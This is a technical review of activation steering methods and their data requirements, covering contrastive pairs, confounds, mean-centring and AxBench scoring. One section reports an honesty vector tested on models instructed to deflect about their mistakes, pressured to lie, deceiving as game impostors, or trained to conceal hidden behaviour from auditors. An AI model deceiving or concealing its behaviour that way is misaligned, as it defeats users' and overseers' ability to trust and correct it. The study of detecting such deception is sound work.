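# Activation Steering Without Contrastive Pairs: Supervision Requirements and Robustness on Unseen Text

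## How activation steering works and what a contrastive pair supplies

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a chosen vector to its internal state partway through the computation. The model's trained weights and the user's prompt stay the same. The added vector can make the text more cheerful, for example, or make the model more likely to refuse a request. Researchers also call the practice activation engineering, or representation engineering when they include methods that alter weights. The field grew quickly. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 from the preceding year.

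The early methods find the steering vector by comparing matched texts. In a contrastive pair, one text shows the target behaviour and the other doesn't, and the two are meant to differ in nothing else. Good pairs are often hard to get. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) give the expense of matched texts as one reason to control writing style without them.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

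A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. While computing these probabilities, the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early work on steering, each vector has 1,600 numbers. It starts as an embedding, which depends on the token, and then passes through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

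Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Steering is possible because a vector that a researcher adds enters the same sum, and every later layer receives it just as it receives the output of an earlier layer.

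### The steering rule

Most methods in this field apply the same rule:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The rest of the model computes with h' in place of h. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Besides v, the user has to choose a layer, token positions and a value of α.

The choice of layer determines how much the model has processed the text before the steering vector is added. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) tested every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. About a third of the way through the layers, activations from texts with and without a behaviour begin to form separate clusters. When the same team applied the layer-13 vector at other layers, the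 effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the information by then. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) also found that middle layers worked best. It compared four places to steer within a layer and found that the residual stream after the feedforward part generally worked best.

The choice of token positions determines which activations receive the vector. Some methods add it near the start of the prompt and rely on attention to carry the effect forward. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt, and they suspect that this limits how strongly they can steer the model before its prose deteriorates.

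The strength α needs the most care of the three choices. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived its effect for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it. The target concept therefore becomes more likely over a range of α, beyond which the probabilities collapse onto a handful of tokens. The peaks also move with the context, so no single α is best for every prompt. The team checked these predictions on eleven language models.

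Values of α from different papers are not comparable, because the size of αv also depends on the length of v. Some researchers rescale v to length one, others rescale it to a common length across behaviours, and others leave it unscaled. The residual stream also grows through the layers, so a vector that is large relative to it at layer 5 may be small at layer 25.

### Three ways to get the vector from pairs

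The earliest of the three methods needs only one pair of prompts and no training. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) take two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each prompt, record the activations at the chosen layer and subtract the second set from the first. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15 in magnitude, and add it to the activations of the user's prompt. With this addition, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult continued it with a declaration of love.

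An expanded version of the paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), describes the results more cautiously. With a wedding vector added, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. That vector worked best at layer 6 of 48, so middle layers are not always the best choice. The love–hate vector lowered a Llama 3 model's toxicity score by 20% on one dataset and by 6% on another. On the second, the text's perplexity, a rough measure of disfluency, rose from 19.3 to 48.0. A vector made from a single pair includes every accidental difference between the two prompts at full strength.

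Contrastive Activation Addition averages such accidents away by using hundreds of pairs. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after the version in the proceedings of the ACL conference. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached. A question might ask whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; one letter stands for accepting the change and the other for refusing it. With a(p, c) for the activation at the answer letter c after question p, the steering vector is

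v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

where the sum runs over N questions, c⁺ is the letter for the target behaviour and c⁻ is the other letter. The question is identical on both sides, so its topic, wording and length drop out. The letter itself does not, and it cancels only if the target behaviour sits behind A about as often as behind B.

The results varied by behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the probabilities were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56. The sycophancy vector had little effect, and adding it slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer instead of raising it.

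Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also start from differences between activations, but they extract the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. Principal component analysis measures variation around the average vector, so if all the differences pointed the same way, subtracting the average would remove the direction they share. When one side of each pair carries out the target behaviour and the other serves as a reference, Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every second difference. Half the vectors then lie on each side of zero, and they vary most along the shared direction. A principal component has no built-in sign, so labels are needed to determine which end means "more". Between 5 and 128 examples usually suffice, although the team attributes some poor runs to superficial features that a small sample happened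 to contain.

Im and Li compared the averaging method with the principal-component method on seven multiple-choice datasets, and averaging did better on all seven. On the dataset about accepting correction, averaging gave the target answer an average probability of 86%, compared with 64% for the principal-component method. But their formula for the principal component leaves out the alternating signs, so the comparison may understate how well the original method works.

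### What subtraction removes

A small invented model shows the arithmetic at work. Suppose an activation has only three coordinates, (truth, style, offset). Truth is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Style is 0 for plain prose and higher for formal prose. The offset, here 5, is whatever the model adds for any text at all. A true statement and its false counterpart, both in plain prose, give

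(1, 0, 5) − (−1, 0, 5) = (2, 0, 0)

The result points along truth alone. Subtraction has removed the offset, and it would also remove any style the two statements shared, since (1, 3, 5) and (−1, 3, 5) give the same vector. The true statement alone would give (1, 0, 5), which points mostly along the offset. Its cosine with the truth axis, a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1, is about 0.2. The second text in a pair supplies a reference point, and subtracting it removes everything the two texts share, even if nobody knows what that is.

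The cancellation assumes that the two sides differ only in the target property. If the true statements are also more formal, the extra formality stays in v. The cancellation also assumes that the model stores the property as roughly the same shift in every text. Im and Li write the ideal case as h⁺ = h⁻ + v\*, with one constant vector v\* for all pairs. This case builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space.

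Under the ideal condition, the average of the differences recovers v\* exactly. Im and Li also prove that, even without this condition, the average difference is the fixed vector that minimizes the mean squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners. The vector is optimal only for the pairs the researcher supplied, so lopsided pairs produce a lopsided vector. Because the theorem concerns distances between activations, it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's output.

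There is a further point about the average, and it matters for everything that follows. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

mean(h⁺ − h⁻) = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Changing which negative text is paired with which positive text leaves v unchanged. For this method, then, pairing matters only when the data is written, because it gives both sets the same mix of topics, styles and lengths. Two unpaired sets with the same mix would in principle work as well. The principal-component method does depend on the pairing, because changing the pairs changes how the individual differences are spread.

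The toy model also shows a drawback of adding the same vector to every statement. With α = 1, the vector (2, 0, 0) turns the false statement (−1, 0, 5) into (1, 0, 5), as intended. But it also turns the true statement (1, 0, 5) into (3, 0, 5), whose first coordinate matches neither original statement. Im and Li found harm of this kind in practice. When the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, the averaged vector lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

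### Kinds of supervision

Methods that do without matched pairs still need information from somewhere. The table sets out the kinds of supervision that later sections examine.

| Supervision | What the researcher supplies | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Two texts per example, alike except for the target | The partner text |
| Unpaired sets | Texts with and without the behaviour, or texts from several classes | Differences between groups |
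| Positive-only data | Texts that show the behaviour | Some other reference, such as the model's ordinary output |
| A single example | One prompt with a wanted or unwanted response | Optimisation of v against the model's own probabilities |
| A written description | A phrase or sentence that names the behaviour | A network that has learned from many other behaviours |
| No labels | A large body of ordinary text | Nothing at first; someone names the directions afterwards |

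Wehner and colleagues group methods by how they use their texts, and their groups don't match these rows. Some methods run texts through the model and record the activations. Others score the model's outputs and adjust the activations until the score improves. A third group learns internal features from unlabelled text and identifies the relevant one later.

The terms papers use for their own data can mislead. Zou and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised, and random pairs of unlabelled texts often work well for it, but their template for concepts explicitly names the target, and they use labels to fix the direction's sign. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, describe their training data as labelled pairs, meaning an instruction and its response. For each concept they have 72 responses that express it, written by another language model,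 and 72 ordinary responses from the model they want to steer. The ordinary responses answer separately sampled instructions and are the same for every concept, so their difference of means uses unpaired sets. Their finetuning baselines discard the negatives, which makes them positive-only.

The choice of negatives also varies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish negatives that express the opposite of the target from random texts that merely lack it. A politeness vector could run from rude text to polite text, or from text in general to polite text.

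### The AxBench score

Several later sections report results on AxBench. A language model acts as judge and gives each steered response three marks, each of them 0, 1 or 2: one for how well the response expresses the concept, one for how closely it relates to the instruction and one for fluency. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

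Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any mark is 0, the score is 0. A response that expresses the concept perfectly and fluently but does not address the question (2, 0 and 2) therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

The scoring is severe because a strong enough push will fill almost any response with the concept while making everything else about it worse. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives figures for a difference-of-means vector in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Raising the steering factor from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept mark from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered the harmonic mean of the other two marks from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, that mean was down to 0.04 and the concept mark was still rising, because the judge still found traces of the concept in incoherent text. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which uses the same three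 marks, reports the same trade-off. A paper that reports only the concept mark therefore omits the results that would show this damage.

Wu and colleagues take ten instructions per concept and try 14 steering factors. They use five instructions to pick the best factor and the other five to measure the score. The test prompts are thus held out, but the method has already had training data for the concept.

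The scale also has no values between 0 and 1. A response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average below 1 means that some responses scored zero. The difference of means averages 0.239 on AxBench, so at least three in four responses got a zero on at least one of the three marks.

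## How factual and stylistic signals get mixed in contrastive data

A contrastive pair cancels only what its two texts share. Suppose a researcher takes true statements from an encyclopedia and false ones from a web forum, so that the true statements are formal and the false ones informal. In the toy model's coordinates (truth, style, offset), with a style of 1 now meaning formal prose and −1 informal prose, each pair gives

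(1, 1, 5) − (−1, −1, 5) = (2, 2, 0)

The offset is gone, but the vector points as much along style as along truth. Its cosine with the truth axis is 2/√8, or about 0.71. Using it to make a model more truthful will also make the model more formal. For example, adding it to a false statement in plain prose, (−1, 0, 5), gives (1, 2, 5), which is more formal than any text in the training data.

### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

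Averaging removes accidents, and a confound is not an accident. Write the difference for pair i as

dᵢ = t + s + eᵢ

where t is the shift that truth causes, s is the shift from the style that comes with it, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. If the peculiarities are independent and average to zero, their mean over N pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A hundred pairs reduce it to about a tenth of its size in a single pair, and ten thousand reduce it to about a hundredth. The style shift s is the same in every pair, so its mean is s for any N. More pairs therefore bring the average closer to t + s, which is (2, 2, 0). They give a more precise estimate of the wrong vector.

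Adding pairs with the opposite bias helps. Let p be the share of pairs in which the true statement is formal and the false one informal, with the styles reversed in the rest. The average difference is then (2, 4p − 2, 0). Its cosine with the truth axis is 0.71 at p = 1 and 0.89 at p = 0.75, and the style component cancels at p = 0.5. Unlike close matching, however, this method removes only the confounds that the researcher already suspects.

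More pairs from the same two sources won't reveal the problem either. The style coordinate alone separates (1, 1, 5) from (−1, −1, 5), so a classifier that used only style would label every such text correctly. Formal falsehoods and informal truths would reveal the problem. The section on unpaired text describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced a topic as a confound.

### Confounds in the data and overlap in the model

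A confound belongs to the texts. Entanglement belongs to the model, and it can spoil a steering vector even when the pairs are perfect.

In the toy model, the truth and style axes are at right angles, so all the mixing above came from the data. Suppose instead that the model represents formality along (−0.6, 0.8, 0). A researcher writes style pairs that state the same facts formally and informally, and obtains a vector along that direction. Each unit of added formality then lowers the truth coordinate by 0.6. Rewriting the pairs can't fix this, because the mixing comes from how the model represents formality.

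Better data fixes a confound, while entanglement requires changing the vector or accepting the side effect. Researchers usually measure the cosine between the estimated directions for the two properties, but a confound can raise that cosine just as entanglement does. For example, the confounded truth vector (2, 2, 0) and a clean style vector (0, 2, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, although the model's own axes are at right angles. A high cosine is evidence of entanglement only if both sets of pairs are free of confounds.

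### StyliTruth: measuring the overlap

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how steering a model towards a literary style affects its accuracy. They asked a model steered towards Shakespearean English which birds can add up numbers as well as humans. Under one existing method, it suggested that some birds might learn arithmetic in colleges. A correct answer would have said, in the same style, that no bird is known to have this ability. They call this loss of accuracy "stylization-induced truthfulness collapse" and attribute it to the entanglement of style and truthfulness in the model's representations.

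The StyliTruth method works on attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer and each produce a short vector. For every head, it computes two average differences between these vectors, stylised minus ordinary responses and truthful minus untruthful answers. It also trains a linear classifier, or probe, on each head's activations at the last token, then ranks the heads by how well the probes recognise style and, separately, truth on validation data. Some heads ranked high on both lists.

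In these shared heads, the style and truth directions had larger absolute cosines than in other heads. Directions from different heads were nearly perpendicular, which Shen and colleagues use to justify treating heads independently. This near-perpendicularity is weak evidence about style and truth, because different heads have unrelated coordinate systems and their vectors would tend to have a cosine near zero whatever they represented.

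The statistics for the first result are inconsistent. The team reports t = 2.7052 and p = 0.0011, but even with unlimited data, a t of that size gives a two-sided p of about 0.007, roughly six times larger. The effect size, −0.717, also has the opposite sign to t. At least one of the printed figures is wrong, though the difference may well be real, since 0.007 is still a small p value.

Shen and colleagues state that their truthful and untruthful answers share style, logic and length, but report no check of this. The answers come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. If its truthful answers are more hedged than its false ones, for example, some of the overlap measured by the cosines comes from that difference in the data.

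### StyliTruth: removing the overlap

For a head on both lists, the team uses a procedure called orthogonal deflation:

1. Stack the style differences from all pairs as the rows of a matrix. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the matrix, and keep the top K. These form the style basis, V.
2. Build the matrix P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by P deletes its component along the style basis.
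3. Multiply every truth difference by P.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to the results and keep the top K directions as the truth basis. Every one of them is perpendicular to the style basis.
5. During generation, add a combination of both bases to the head's output.

The strengths in the last step vary by token. For each basis direction, the method measures how far the current activation falls short of the average activation for stylised (or truthful) text and scales the edit in proportion, so a token that already matches the target gets almost no edit.

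In the toy model, deflation recovers the truth direction exactly when the mixing comes only from the data. The confounded truth vector is (2, 2, 0) and the style axis is (0, 1, 0), so deleting the style component leaves (2, 0, 0). If the truth and style directions are themselves entangled, with truth along (1, 0, 0) and style along (−0.6, 0.8, 0), deflation turns the truth vector into (0.64, 0.48, 0). This vector is perpendicular to the style direction, but its cosine with the truth axis is only 0.8.

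Deflation leaves the style vector unchanged, so one unit of it still lowers truth by 0.6. In this example, StyliTruth makes up the loss by also adding 0.94 of the deflated truth vector, which brings the truth coordinate back to zero. Because the deflated vector is perpendicular to the style direction, adding it doesn't undo any of the style edit. Adding the original truth vector would also have restored truth, but it would have undone 36% of the style edit.

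Shen and colleagues argue that deflation discards very little information about truth, only about K/d of it, where d is the number of coordinates in a head's output. This estimate assumes that the truth differences have no particular tendency to line up with the style basis, but the team applies deflation to the heads where it found that they do. In the example above, the loss is 0.6², or 36%, however many coordinates the head has. One of the team's figures also shows that stylised and ordinary activations largely coincide in the deflated truth subspace. Step 3 removes the main style directions from that subspace, so the overlap confirms that the algebra was carried out but adds little evidence about the model.

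### What StyliTruth achieved

The team tested the method on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, with 3,998 pairs for Shakespeare's style and 4,089 for the style of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. A classifier judged whether each response had the target style, and a language model judged whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were both truthful and informative. The table gives the main results. DRESS is an earlier method that isolates a style subspace but uses no data about truth, and LM-Steer applies a linear transformation to the model's output embeddings.

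| Target style | Method | Responses in the style | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Contrastive Activation Addition | 81.3% | 13.9% |
| Shakespeare | DRESS | 97.5% | 33.3% |
| Shakespeare | StyliTruth | 97.5% | 38.9% |
| *Red Chamber* | LM-Steer | 7.5% | 59.7% |
| *Red Chamber* | Contrastive Activation Addition | 96.3% | 29.2% |
| *Red Chamber* | DRESS | 98.8% | 30.6% |
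| *Red Chamber* | StyliTruth | 91.3% | 50.0% |

The comparison has no row for the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much each method reduced truthfulness. On the Chinese data, LM-Steer barely changed the style and left 59.7% of answers truthful and informative, which suggests that StyliTruth, at 50.0%, still caused some loss.

Every truth score in the table is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests a test set of only 72 questions. If so, the model answered 10 questions acceptably in Shakespeare's style with Contrastive Activation Addition, 24 with DRESS and 28 with StyliTruth. StyliTruth's 18-answer lead over Contrastive Activation Addition is too large to put down to chance, but its four-answer lead over DRESS is smaller than the sampling error. Its 14-answer lead over DRESS in the style of the Chinese novel is better evidence of a difference between the two.

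An ablation on the Chinese data that removed one component at a time shows that deflation accounts for only part of the improvement. Without deflation, the share of truthful and informative answers fell from 50.0% to 31.9%. Without the token-by-token strengths, it fell at least as far. The printed figure for that variant is 20.2%, but this is probably a misprint, because the combined score beside it is only consistent with 29.2%.

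The comparison also favours StyliTruth because it learns the truth direction from a second set of 2,312 pairs, drawn from TruthfulQA, which is also the source of the test questions. Shen and colleagues don't describe how they kept these pairs separate from the test questions. Methods that steer only style don't use this extra data. StyliTruth also doesn't solve the problem, since one of the five Shakespearean answers that the team chose to display repeats the myth that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat.

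StyliTruth is therefore a demanding fix for someone who lacks good pairs, because it requires clean pairs for the style and for every property that the style edit might damage.

### Replacing facts with placeholders

A different approach keeps facts out of the pairs. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, steer customer-support replies to sound either empathetic or formal. These replies must repeat details such as the customer's name and order number exactly. If such details appear on only one side of a pair, they end up in the style vector.

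The team's contrastive pairs use placeholders, such as a tag for "product", in place of specific facts. The program masks incoming messages in the same way. It finds the customer's name, order number, product and complaint with pattern matching and a standard tool for recognising names, and classifies urgency and sentiment with simple word lists. It stores these values in a small graph and replaces each one in the message with its placeholder. The model then generates a steered reply to the masked message, and the program replaces the placeholders in the reply with the stored values, deleting any that have no value.

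Placeholders remove one known source of s. They do not address length, format or any topic that the extraction tools miss, and they do not help when the target behaviour is itself about facts, as truthfulness is.

The style vectors show signs of such a leftover. In a pilot on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the empathetic and formal directions, averaged across layers, was 0.53 with the difference of means and 0.41 with a principal component. They chose the principal component because it kept the styles further apart, but even 0.41 is high for two such different registers. The two sets of pairs may share a confound. For instance, the examples in the requested style may have been more polished than the others in both sets.

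The main study covered six Llama models and 600 artificial support cases, each answered in both styles. No reply contained a stray placeholder, but the replies reproduced only 1.2% to 3.7% of the stored values, depending on the model, because the steered models usually left the placeholders out. The measure is somewhat harsh, since it counts the urgency and sentiment labels, which a good reply need not repeat. Even so, the replies recovered urgency more often than any other type of value.

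The team ran 100 cases on Llama 2 7B Chat with and without masking to isolate its effect. In the empathetic replies, masking raised the recovery of stored values from 0% to 0.56%, or roughly four values out of 750. Without masking, these replies never repeated a name, product or order number, which makes them a weak baseline. The reported significance is also doubtful. The team reports a p value of 0.0001 after correcting for multiple comparisons, but an effect size of 0.225 with 100 cases per condition gives an uncorrected p value of about 0.11, or about 0.03 if the test treats the cases as pairs.

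More importantly, both conditions used the same steering vector. The experiment therefore tested whether masking the customer's message helps, but not whether a vector from placeholder pairs is cleaner than one from ordinary text. Testing that would require a second vector, built from the same pairs with the facts left in.

### The case for keeping pairs

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe contrastive pairs as generally straightforward to construct. They also acknowledge that depending on pairs is an inherent limitation of existing methods, and they plan to look for ways to avoid it.

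The AUSteer method changes at most 100 individual coordinates inside the model. To choose them, it records whether each coordinate is higher for the positive or the negative text in each pair. A coordinate's score is the share of pairs that give the more common result. AUSteer then multiplies the highest-scoring coordinates by a factor that depends on their scores.

For reasoning tasks, contrastive pairs are easy to build. The positive text is a question with its correct answer, and the negative text is the same question with a wrong one. Feng and colleagues also propose a general method in which a sentence encoder, a model that measures similarity of meaning, picks the wrong answer most similar to the correct one. Pairs rebuilt this way performed almost the same as the original pairs on Llama 2 7B Chat, with average accuracies of 61.53% and 61.34% over five reasoning and mathematics tasks.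 The unsteered model scored 56.01%. On Gemma 2 9B, between 300 and 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000.

This is good evidence that pairs are easy to make when a task has an answer key, which writing styles and personality traits lack. The result about the number of pairs applies only to accidental differences within pairs (eᵢ in the equation above), not to confounds. AUSteer's scoring rule doesn't filter out confounds either. In the encyclopedia example, the coordinates for truth and style both increase in every pair, so both get a perfect score.

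On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Feng and colleagues raised accuracy from 70.52% to 74.53% by changing a single coordinate, a larger gain than they got from changing the whole attention head it belonged to. To explain why, they show that the coordinate promotes "yes" on a question whose answer is yes. A coordinate that simply favoured the word "yes" would do the same on that question, and would raise accuracy on any test set with enough questions whose answer is yes. Directions that encode an answer's label instead of its correctness are a known failure, discussed further in the section on diagnosing interventions.

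Style is harder to isolate. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, asked a language model to paraphrase an author's text while changing only one aspect of its style, such as tone, structure or perspective. The model could change tone and vocabulary while altering little else, but when it changed structure or perspective, other aspects tended to change too. The resulting steering directions also shared a large component, which Tran and colleagues interpret as the author's overall style. But any difference common to all the pairs, such as the paraphrasing model's own habits, could also produce a component like this.

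### Fifty careful pairs for honesty

The strongest results for curated pairs come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The prompt has two versions, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model responds to both, and a logistic regression on the averaged activations of these responses gives the vector.

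The design holds role, topic and question fixed but doesn't control the responses. A model that deflects may also write more vaguely or at a different length, and the vector could capture those differences too.

The team also uses the classifier's boundary between honest and dishonest activations to steer selectively. Let ρ be an activation's position along the unit-length honesty direction v̂, and m the position of the boundary. Two new rules change an activation only if ρ is below m. The target rule moves it to a fixed position on the honest side. The mirror rule adds 2α(m − ρ)v̂, which at α = 1 reflects the activation across the boundary, so activations just below m hardly move. The team compared both rules with the ordinary one, which adds αv to every activation.

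Llama 3.3 70B scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when instructed to deflect in 112 new scenarios similar to the training scenarios. Steering raised this to 75 with the ordinary rule, 77 with the target rule and 62 with the mirror rule. The model scored 93 when the prompt asked for honesty. The team then applied the same vector in four settings unlike the training scenarios.

| Setting | Measure | Unsteered | Target rule | Mirror rule |
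|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie | Honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive crewmates | Crewmate wins, with only the impostors steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, models trained to conceal a behaviour | Hidden behaviours an investigator found | 42–44% | 83–91% (both rules) | 83–91% (both rules) |
| A model that became broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice | Honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

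The improvements on MASK and in Among Us also appeared in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. For the last two settings, the team applied the original Llama model's vector to further-trained versions of that model. Because the vector transfers so widely, it probably doesn't mainly represent something specific to the 50 scenarios, such as workplace mistakes. It could still reflect a broader confound, since a direction for conceding whatever another speaker asks about would also make impostors lose and help an investigator.

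Some of the gains came with a loss of general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the Llama model's score fell from 82.2 to 65.8 under the target rule, to 78.9 under the mirror rule, and by about 13 points under the ordinary rule. The activations of ordinary, harmless text often lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule changed them heavily when no change was needed. Herbster and colleagues left the ordinary rule out of the Among Us test so that they could attribute the impostors' losses to honesty rather than poorer play. But the target rule lowered the MMLU score even more, so the mirror rule's 80% in Among Us is more trustworthy than the target rule's result.

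Wu and colleagues found that simple prompting outperforms steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference between that result and their own to the quality of their training data and the choice of layer. Two comparisons are consistent with this. On MASK, the ordinary rule reached 77.1%, between the two new rules, so selective steering can't explain the gain there. On AuditBench, investigators using the benchmark's original honesty vector found the hidden behaviour in only 35–39% of cases, fewer than with no steering. But that vector differed from the new one in both its pairs and the rule for applying it, and the team did not run its own method with a less careful set of pairs at the same layer, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the pairs.

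## Building a direction from unpaired text

For many steering targets, researchers have examples but no matching counterexamples. Someone who wants a model to continue a story as fantasy can collect fantasy stories, but a fantasy story has no natural opposite. The difference of means still works because it depends on two averages, not on how the texts are paired. The researcher only needs a second set of texts whose average can be subtracted, and the quality of the vector depends on the choice of that set.

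### Subtracting the average of general text

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average activation on general text. They split each activation from the target corpus into three parts:

xᵢ = aᵢf + b + nᵢ

Here f is the direction for the behaviour in the corpus, aᵢ is how strongly token i shows it, b is the offset, and nᵢ is noise, meaning whatever the token doesn't share with the rest of the corpus. Over many tokens the noise averages out, leaving a multiple of f plus b. The average over general text is roughly b. The method, called mean-centring, has four steps:

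1. Run the model on the target corpus and average the activations at one layer over all tokens.
2. Do the same with a sample of text like the model's training data.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Multiply the result by a steering strength and add it to the activation at the final token.

Without the subtraction, or centring, the vector is mostly offset. Jorgensen and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to make vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the words closest to each vector. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

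Centring produced its clearest measured gain in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The team averaged activations over prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the activations for a prompt without examples. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Two tasks, capitals and English–French translation, accounted for most of the improvement. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset didn't predict whether it would help there.

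Mean-centring also compared well with a contrastive pair in a test where GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of toxic comments. Steering with a centred vector from a corpus of loving texts produced less toxic and more positive continuations than steering with the vector from the pair "Love" and "Hate". A centred vector from comments that were merely non-toxic lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive.

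As with confounded pairs, adding more data doesn't remove the traits that all the texts in the corpus share, because every shared trait counts as part of f. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the loving texts, so the vector includes any GPT-3.5 habit common to all of them as well as the love.

### What the background has to share

The toy model shows what happens to such a habit. Suppose every text in the target corpus is true and formal, (1, 1, 5), and that general text averages out to no particular truth value and no particular style, (0, 0, 5). Mean-centring gives

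(1, 1, 5) − (0, 0, 5) = (1, 1, 0)

The offset is gone but the style stays. The cosine with the truth axis is 0.71, the same as for the confounded pairs of encyclopedia and forum texts. If the researcher instead subtracts a background that is as formal as the corpus, the style goes too:

(1, 1, 5) − (0, 1, 5) = (1, 0, 0)

The background thus replaces the partner text of a pair, but it only has to match on average. A half-and-half mixture of plain texts, (0, 0, 5), and very formal ones, (0, 2, 5), would work equally well. An informal background, (0, −1, 5), would be worse than general text, because it gives (1, 2, 0), with a cosine of only 0.45. Any property whose average differs between the two sets remains in the vector, including properties nobody checked. So for fantasy stories, other fiction of similar length is a better background than a sample of the web.

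Matched alternatives are still worth using where they exist. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses the difference of class means for an unpaired dataset of positive and negative sentences. When the data includes several answers to each question, the paper instead contrasts answers to the same question, because this reduces confounding by content.

The background also helps to define the target. A vector for positive sentiment could use either negative or neutral text as its background, and *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) treats these as two separate vectors. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) adds a third option, averaging both poles and subtracting neutral sentences. The difference between the poles cancels and only what they share remains, which suits someone who wants more political content regardless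 of which side it favours. *The Geometry of Conceptors* calls positive minus negative "bipolar", while *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* calls the same subtraction "unipolar", so a reader comparing results should go by the formula.

### Opposite or random negatives

A lemma by Taimeskhanov and colleagues makes it possible to work out what the choice between opposite and random negatives changes. In their simplified model, where concepts are sets of tokens, each context contains tokens from one concept only. Let a be the probability of a token after a context from its own concept, and b its lower probability after any other context. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The value of M is

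- log(a/b) for a token in the target concept;
- −s · log(a/b) for any other token, where s is the share of the negative texts that come from that token's own concept.

The first expression doesn't contain the negatives. Suppose a is ten times b, α is 1, and the three concepts are the target, its opposite and an unrelated one. The multipliers before rescaling are then as follows.

| Negative texts | Target tokens | Opposite tokens | Unrelated tokens |
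|---|---|---|---|
| All from the opposite concept | × 10 | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| Half opposite, half unrelated | × 10 | × 0.32 | × 0.32 |

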